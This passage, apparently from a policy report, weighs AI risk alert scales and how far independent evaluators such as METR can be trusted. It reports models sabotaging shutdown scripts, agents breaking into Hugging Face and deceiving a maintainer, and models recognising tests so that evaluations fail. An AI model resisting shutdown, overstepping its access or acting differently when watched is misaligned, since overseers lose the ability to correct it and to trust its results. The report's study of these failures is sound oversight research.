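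Under this scheme, every known incident from the summer of 2026 would be a deviation, since none caused close to $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control because they worry that a loose definition would lead to "crying wolf" and make people skeptical of the larger danger. That is a good reason to use the phrase "loss of control" carefully, but the scheme can't provide early warning, because an event changes category only once the damage is enormous. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine," but the scheme doesn't identify which ones.

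Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, uses test results, which are available much earlier. Its monitoring platform, launched in 2025, runs standard tests on models from 15 developers and combines their capability and safety results into separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest loss-of-control index had risen 50% in a year. An index can show gradual changes that would not register on a six-step scale. It is also easier to reproduce, because anyone who runs the same tests should get similar numbers.

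The summer's incidents suggest that such an index can miss a lot. The first report described OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models as consistently low risk, and less than a year later those two families were behind all the incidents IST rated. This isn't a fair test of the platform, because the models were newer, some of their safeguards were off, and OpenAI and Anthropic run many hacking tests and have published what went wrong in them. But the platform's loss-of-control measure relies partly on a test of whether models answer questions honestly, and a model could pass that test and still break into a server to finish a task.

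Concordia AI also worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on a framework that attaches actions to levels. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's "yellow lines" and "red lines." A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. These are instructions for developers rather than alerts for the public, but IST's scale has nothing like them. IST wants its levels to help people choose "proportionate safeguards," yet the scale doesn't list any. When IST announced Level 2, it asked policymakers and companies to pay attention, ask questions and seek clarity, which they could have done at any level.

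### Severity and confidence in one number

IST's scale combines several kinds of criteria. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 is mostly based on evidence, since it depends on whether a behavior has appeared outside the laboratory. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is mostly based on damage. Other criteria are based on the number of incidents or indicators.

This can give a higher level to a case that most people would want to hear about less urgently. Suppose researchers find, in a single controlled test, that a model can copy itself to outside servers and resist every attempt to remove it. That is Level 1, while several companies' customer service chatbots regularly telling small lies about delivery times could be Level 3, because the pattern is consistent across different deployments.

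Combining severity and probability in one scale can make sense, as it does for asteroid hazards, because astronomers can calculate both. The UK's terrorism levels describe only likelihood, so "severe" means that an attack is highly likely, regardless of how many people it might kill. For AI, nobody can calculate the probability well, and a single number makes it hard to tell whether a monitor raised the level because it learned of a worse danger or became surer of an old one. The monitor could avoid this by stating the two judgments separately, for example "potentially severe, based on one laboratory test."

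### The color-coded terrorism alerts

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the United States government introduced a color-coded scale to warn the public about the threat of terrorism. Its five levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

The national level was never green or blue. It rose from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004, for about three months in total, and then stayed at yellow until the system ended in 2011. The government also set separate levels for particular industries. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, it raised flights from Britain to the United States to red for a few days, the only time it used that color. It raised the rest of commercial aviation to orange and never lowered it, so travelers heard airport announcements about the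 orange level for more than four years.

A five-level scale can carry much more information than a yes-or-no alarm, but this one carried very little because the country was at yellow about 97% of the time. Officials also had a strong incentive not to lower the level. Nobody could prove that it was too high, but everyone would remember if they lowered it and an attack followed.

The colors also came with little useful advice for the public. Federal agencies had protective measures to take at each level, but ordinary people mostly heard that they should be vigilant and carry on as normal. During the orange alert of February 2003, officials suggested that families keep plastic sheeting and duct tape to seal a room against a chemical attack. Stores sold out of both, and comedians joked about the advice for weeks. During the next orange alert, which coincided with the invasion of Iraq, a survey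 by the US Conference of Mayors put cities' extra security costs at about $70 million a week.

A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to it. In April 2011 the government replaced the colors with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert had to include a description of the threat, recommended actions and an end date.

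The new system had the opposite problem. By December 2015 the government had issued no alerts, because no threat had met the standard. It then added a third type of message, a bulletin about general trends, which was the same kind of lower level that WHO's critics had asked for. It renewed those bulletins for years.

A well-designed AI scale would have an advantage over the color scale. Terrorism officials relied on secret intelligence and couldn't explain why they had changed the level, while an AI monitor could usually publish its reasons. But IST's criteria could make its scale even harder to lower. The criteria set no limit on how old an indication can be. Read literally, they permanently ruled out Level 0 as soon as a researcher first saw a model deceive someone in a test, regardless of any later improvement.

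An end date helps only if the organization that issued the alert is willing to let it end. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, which forces a regular review. WHO declared polio an emergency in 2014 and has kept renewing its recommendations, even though the International Health Regulations do not allow them to continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records another meeting in May 2026. Polio is still dangerous, and the renewals may well be justified, but after 12 years the emergency is no longer a sign that something has changed.

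### How many levels an AI monitor needs

Alert levels are useful only if people would act differently when the level changes. The tsunami centers' levels meet this test, since an advisory means leaving the beach and a warning means evacuating. Most of the colors in the US terrorism scale did not call for different actions.

In 2026, a monitor of AI agents could ask outsiders to do perhaps two clearly different things: take easy precautions, such as searching their logs, or stop using a particular model. That suggests two public levels, a watch and a warning, rather than six. More levels would make sense only if developers, customers or regulators agreed in advance on further actions for them.

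The watch matters more, because WHO lacked that level in 2014 and still does. After the Hugging Face breach, a monitor that could issue only a full warning would have faced a choice like WHO's. The agents had certainly broken in, but the damage was limited and nobody knew whether something worse would follow. On that evidence, it would have been hard to justify telling every customer to abandon OpenAI's models, but easy to justify a watch asking other companies to search their own records.

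## What evidence about a model should justify an alert

Before a monitor can choose between a watch and a warning, it has to work out what its evidence supports, and headlines are a poor guide to that. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* added in its headline that the models "might be developing a new 'survival drive.'" To support that claim, a monitor would have to answer four questions:

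- Did the behavior occur?
- How often does it occur?
- Why does it occur?
- Would it occur in real use?

The evidence can be very strong on one of these questions and almost absent on another, so a monitor should state its confidence in each answer. It should score severity, meaning how much harm the behavior could do in real use, separately from confidence, as with graded alert levels.

### The shutdown experiments

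The headline was about Palisade Research's shutdown tests, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged 79 of the first 100 shutdowns. Partway through a series of simple math problems, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model could open and edit the shutdown script, for example by replacing it with one that did nothing.

Palisade's published transcripts show that the behavior occurred. The result of 79 in 100 also gives a fairly good estimate of how often o3 sabotaged the script in that setup, with a 95% range of roughly 70% to 86%. But that estimate doesn't apply to AI models in general. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never sabotaged the script. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once Palisade told them to "allow yourself to be shut down," while three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script despite that instruction.

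Critics pointed out that the models couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, as Palisade had told them to. Palisade then told them to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished. Sabotage became rarer, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs. Moving the instruction into the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to put ahead of a user's requests, made sabotage more common, for reasons Palisade couldn't explain.

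*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Palisade's larger study of 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. However, Live Science reported that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment. A monitor that repeated either figure without checking the transcripts could badly mislead its audience.

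### Why the models did it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the instructions were still ambiguous. According to Thorstad, the team explicitly told three models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models a more capable system would replace them. In a control experiment, the team asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, and they complied every time. Gemini's written reasoning often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle.

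Palisade replied that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation," Live Science reported. It thought the most likely cause was training that rewards models more for finishing tasks than for following instructions carefully. It also argued that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions," according to Futurism.

DeepMind's results are good evidence against a survival drive in these models, because a strong drive shouldn't disappear when someone adds a clearer sentence to the prompt. They are much weaker evidence against Palisade's explanation, which, like DeepMind's, doesn't require the model to care about surviving. A model trained to finish tasks might resist a shutdown that interrupts its task but accept one that the prompt has made part of the task.

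Palisade found that sabotage rose substantially when it warned models that they would "never run again," but it thought the models had probably recognized the unrealistic warning as fiction. The models' own explanations don't settle the question either. One model's explanation was that it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when Palisade had told it to do the opposite.

### What later models do

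Thorstad notes that the math problems were a single artificial task in which nothing harmful could happen. Palisade Research later put a model in charge of a robot dog with a shutdown button. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. But Palisade had still designed this demonstration to look for shutdown resistance.

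The best evidence about models doing ordinary work comes from *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026). They took recordings of agents doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop and observed what each of seven models did next. They ran this test 63,000 times. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator.

On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' conversations. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the second benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded 0.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with o3's 79%, because Biyani and colleagues counted any reply that refused, postponed or carried on working, while Palisade counted sabotage.

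On the second benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 complied with every request to stop when the signature check was available, but failed to comply in 23% of tests without it. This may be sensible caution, since an attacker can fake a request to stop. When the researchers hid fake requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. A high refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the model could verify the request.

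Some models kept working even after verifying that a shutdown request was genuine. In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures to comply came after the signature check had succeeded. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had a finished fix to submit. That looks a lot like the task-finishing habit Palisade had suspected.

### What each stage would have justified

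A monitor following this dispute would have had to decide four times what to publish. The severity scores in the table are judgments about the models of the time.

| Stage | Confidence | Severity | Justified response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 sabotages 79 of 100 shutdowns | High that it occurred; low on the cause and on real use | Low | Entry in a public register |
| Clearer instructions reduce sabotage without ending it | High that a written instruction can fail; low on real use | Low, but likely to rise with capability | Technical notice to companies running agents |
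| DeepMind's wording ends it in three models | Fairly high that these models had no strong survival drive | Unchanged | Keep the notice and add the wording that worked |
| Seven later models, 2026 | High that some ignore verified requests during realistic work | Moderate, since agents now have more access to real systems | Updated notice naming the models and settings with the highest rates |

None of these stages justified a public alert. Palisade itself wrote in July 2025 that the current generation of models posed "no significant threat," and most people could have done nothing with a warning. Companies running agents could put the off switch where the agent couldn't edit it, a useful step that took little effort. A technical notice would have been enough to tell them to do this.

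A documented case of an agent disabling its shutdown controls while working for a customer would show that this behavior occurs in real use, and a monitor could reasonably issue a watch the same day.

### Lessons from a chimp

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argued that much of the evidence on scheming was too weak to support strong claims in either direction. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

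The researchers who taught apes to sign lived closely with their animals and remembered the most impressive moments, such as when a chimp called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

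One of Summerfield and colleagues' four criticisms of research on scheming is that it relies on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. People retelling the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model.

The second criticism is that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. One study of cheating at chess counted some moves as attempts to hack the game when they were merely unexpected.

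They also think the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. A researcher who gives a model conflicting instructions about shutdown may only be measuring how it handles conflicting instructions. They suggest a harmless comparison, in which the model has to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much over dessert, the shutdown result is alarming only because the scenario is about shutdown.

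Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing," which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments haven't established.

Palisade's work holds up better than some other studies because Palisade counted every run, published its transcripts and varied the instructions. The main weakness was the lack of a control in which finishing the task didn't conflict with shutting down. DeepMind later ran that control.

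Summerfield and colleagues also answer the objection that one anecdote is enough to show a worst case. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. Nobody can tell whether the player is cheating or mistaken until they see whether it happens again. They concede that AI changes much faster than chimps do, and that researchers should sometimes publish early. But in their view the field had gone too far in favoring speed over rigor.

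The most important objection for alerts is that a possible catastrophe justifies accepting weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers who let the stakes influence how they read the evidence risk groupthink and can damage the whole field's credibility. Under the cost-loss rule, the stakes should affect the threshold, which depends on C and L, but not p, the probability that the danger is real. A monitor that thinks a grave danger has a 20% chance of being real may be right to issue an alert, but it must report that probability.

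Some later work fits their advice better. Two months after the critique, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with Apollo Research, reported only behaviors "consistent with scheming in controlled tests."

Real incidents also show that coercion and deception can occur outside a scripted story, though they don't establish how often. Summerfield and colleagues had criticized a fictional scenario that left a model few options besides blackmail. Anthropic (2026) has since described the coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer as an attempt to coerce him, and in July 2026 agents deceived a real maintainer during the UK institute's own hacking exercise.

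### A flawed test or a dangerous disposition

Experts disagreed in a similar way about the break-in at Hugging Face. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said of the agent, "It's not gone rogue." He thought it had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the test well.

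There is good evidence that the test setup contributed. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to the benchmark's creators, 30–40% of the hacking problems were impossible to solve in the intended way. They also report that impossible problems led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that normally block hacking, and it includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its own account of what went wrong.

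The impossible problems explain why the agents wanted to cheat, but not why hundreds joined an attack they recognized as unethical. The instructions told each agent to use one specific flaw, and the agents discussed this limit at length while working to get around it. Customers will also sometimes give agents impossible tasks by accident, so the problem isn't limited to tests.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Researchers interviewed for Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) also thought better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents.

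The outside investigation couldn't settle the dispute, because its agreed scope left out three questions: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. A monitor deciding whether to issue an alert in July didn't need the answers, because the agents had broken into a real company and the dispute affected only what to recommend. If the tests were at fault, developers should check their test environments, and if the models were, customers should limit what their agents can reach. These precautions were easy enough that the monitor could recommend both.

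### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It makes clean test results less reliable, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently with customers.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier models can often recognize evaluations. It measures this for each model and shows which tests are easiest to recognize. There are limits to how realistic a test can be, though. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the dangers worth testing for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so the task itself gives a model reason to suspect a test.

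How recognizing a test affects a model's behavior is less clear. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behavior, and adding such reasoning reduced it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A monitor probably has to check for the effect in each model instead of assuming it.

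Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and safe models pass the test 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the monitor's estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model usually recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

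*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as evidence that proprietary models recognize tests. In a 2026 Anthropic document it cites, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. When an evaluator declines for a reason like this, a monitor should publish that as "no result", since silence might look like a pass.

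A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make bad results harder to interpret. If Gemini took the shutdown notice for a puzzle, it may have disabled the script because that seemed to be the right answer. Building tests from real work, as Biyani and colleagues did, is a partial remedy. Outside judges found the tests based on developers' conversations significantly harder to recognize as tests than those based on benchmarks.

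### What a hundred clean runs can show

Even if a model never recognizes a test, a small number of clean runs can't rule out rare behavior. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is approximately:

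p = 3/n

Claude 4 Opus never sabotaged the script in 100 of Palisade's runs, but its true rate of sabotage in that setup could still have been as high as 3%. At that rate, a model handling a million similar tasks a day would misbehave 30,000 times. A thousand runs without sabotage would lower the upper limit to 0.3%.

In Anthropic's July search, about one test run in 23,500 involved unauthorized access to a real organization. A monitor would need about 70,000 runs without such access to show with 95% confidence that a new model's rate was lower.

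The rule assumes that the runs are independent, but similar runs may not be. Biyani and colleagues ran 3,000 tests of each model on developers' conversations, and four models complied every time. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.1%, but the tests came from only 50 conversations. If a model always reacted the same way within a conversation, the monitor would have only 50 independent observations and an upper limit of 6%. The true limit is probably between the two.

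A test that finds no problem also covers only the behavior it measured. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped almost every time Biyani and colleagues asked it to, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that the model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

One bad run, by contrast, is enough to show that a behavior can occur. The monitor needs more runs to estimate how often.

### An evidence standard to publish in advance

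If a monitor decides what counts as enough evidence only after seeing a result, its own staff will press it to publish and the developer will press it to wait. It could reduce this pressure by publishing a standard beforehand. The table below gives one version, in which each grade includes the requirements of the grades above it.

| Grade | New requirement | Likely delay | Most it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
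| 1. Transcripts | Two people have read the complete transcripts and prompts | 1–2 days | Register entry |
| 2. Replication | The behavior recurs in at least 100 fresh runs, preferably by another team, and the monitor reports every run | About 1 week | Technical notice |
| 3. Controls | The monitor has tried clearer instructions, a harmless cover story and a version without conflicting goals | 1–2 weeks | Watch, if severity is high |
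| 4. Developer's response | The developer has had 7 days to check its logs for the same behavior in real use | Up to 1 week, alongside the controls | Watch, if severity is moderate |
| 5. Outside review | Independent investigators have examined the raw records | About 4 weeks | Warning |

The delays are estimates, but a few cases suggest they are realistic. A participant in a one-week BlueDot project sprint set out to replicate Palisade's experiment. Anthropic took about a day to find its first three incidents, so a week should be enough for a developer's initial search. If the developer doesn't reply, the monitor should say so and proceed with the alert. Otherwise, any company could block an alert by staying silent.

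Outside review takes longest. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on the terms of their investigation on July 29, four weeks before they published. They used an estimated $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although the same model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. A monitor should therefore also publish what the reviewers were allowed to see.

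Meeting all five requirements would take about seven weeks, which is too long to wait before issuing a watch. The attack on Hugging Face came two months after the first message OpenAI's agents left for each other. If a possible danger is severe and people have little time to act, the monitor should be able to issue a watch at a lower grade, provided it lists the requirements it hasn't met.

For real incidents, the monitor could require logs from the affected organization and confirmation from a second party instead of replication, because nobody should repeat a break-in to verify it. By July 21, Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described the intrusion, so a monitor could have issued a watch that day with the cause marked "unknown," 36 days before the outside review appeared.

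## Why people believe or doubt an independent monitor

Few people who read a public alert can inspect the transcripts behind it or repeat the test, so they have to decide whether to trust the monitor that issued it. Their trust should depend on four things:

- Competence: can the monitor tell a dangerous model from a harmless one?
- Independence: can anyone who gains or loses from its findings influence them?
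- Access: how much of the relevant evidence has it seen?
- Track record: how did its earlier judgments turn out?

It is hard for a monitor to be strong on all four, because the monitor with the deepest access usually depends most on the developer's permission. The two researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki searched the public web, so they needed nobody's permission to publish, but they could only infer what OpenAI had known. METR's investigators read the private reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI decided which dates they could examine.

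Competence can also conflict with independence, because the developer of a frontier model would like to hire the people best able to evaluate it. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

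### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR has little financial reason to please developers. It lives mainly on donations, accepts no money from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier developers' employees. It does use a lot of free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when someone runs a model. METR's *Updates* put the commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 at around $71 million, and the free computing credits it used while investigating the Hugging Face attack were worth less than 1% of that. But METR still relies on OpenAI for access to the company's transcripts.

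OpenAI at first planned to host the investigators for two days. It gave them a fuller set of transcripts and invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. The agreed scope still excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

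In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher, but the admission is good evidence that dependence on access can affect what a monitor publishes, even when the developer doesn't pay it.

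### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR did several pieces of work on Anthropic in 2026, under different terms. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

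METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, went much deeper. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team spent eleven weeks on it, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised the team.

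| METR's work | What METR could see | Developer's power over the text | What the developer did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (August) | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages | Could redact nonpublic information | Limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to 30 |
| Mythos 5.1 before release, Anthropic (September) | Company data, one interview and 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit | METR has not listed the edits |
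| Misalignment risk review, Anthropic (October) | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact | Made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research, Anthropic (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact nonpublic information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

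METR's conclusion that the speed-up was about twofold goes further than the public evidence. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that includes other developers' models gives 1.4. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably think the change was small. To accept METR's conclusion, they have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

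Anthropic may have a good reason for the redactions, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. But the same information is commercially valuable, and Anthropic, which would lose by publishing it, decided what to remove. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A government body that read the full text could say whether they were justified. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

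Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer, midway through and before METR had reached any conclusion. Dropping a question protects a company better than redacting the answer, because the monitor then has no answer to publish. Readers know about this case only because METR was free to mention it.

Even so, METR's access gave outsiders information they could not have got otherwise. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but one still below a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

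### Does criticism cost a monitor its access?

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later Anthropic let METR begin METR's deepest assessment there so far. This is evidence that METR does not have to flatter Anthropic to get access. But METR notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, and nobody can count the evaluators whom companies did not invite because they seemed too hostile.

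Anthropic has since offered better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access." The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news story, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic has given up its veto over what the team publishes. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

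These terms are a clear improvement on a general right to redact. How much they would have changed the November assessment depends on how broadly Anthropic reads the category for model architecture. The arrangement is also voluntary, unlike the bank supervision Anthropic compares it to, where examiners work inside the largest banks and the banks can't ask them to leave.

A monitor that works with several developers depends less on any one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

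Deep access also makes a monitor a target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security. A monitor that leaked one developer's secrets would probably lose its access to every developer, however good its research was.

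### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A monitor inside a company also relies on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." In an Associated Press report that covered both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

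The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company can have good reasons to control how its staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But whichever account is right, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about METR may answer METR's next question more cautiously, and METR may never notice what that person left out.

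Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help. Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, but this encouragement doesn't protect them from dismissal. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it doesn't list nonprofit evaluators among the recipients.

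### How often companies respond

A monitor builds a track record when someone confirms its findings, and often only the developer can. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for such confirmation. Its researchers collected 449 evaluations of frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers classified 211 of them as adverse, about an identifiable model or developer, and something that could be a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

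Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a public statement in which the company credited the finding and described a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no adequate response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments did slightly better, as 40 of the 211 findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

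The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that repaired a flaw without saying so, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. A company may also have concluded that the finding was wrong. But a silent repair does about as little for a monitor's credibility as no repair, because the public learns neither that the danger was real nor that the warning worked. Developers publicly confirmed and acted on only 25 significant findings in about three and a half years, which gives the public little to judge evaluators by.

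Huo's NPR story *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. These two problems make each other worse, because if the science were settled, anyone could rerun a test and catch a biased evaluator. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

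### Four levels of assurance

People outside a company often can't tell a brief look at its documents from a thorough inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes labeling the difference with four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and assess the whole organization rather than mainly one system.

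AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the proposal appeared, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more nonpublic information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

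Even the best audit available today can't rule out serious deception by the company being audited. METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, such as internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not get to try the unreleased models itself.

Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient one. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as a US board has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal.

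### Auditors under the White House Accord

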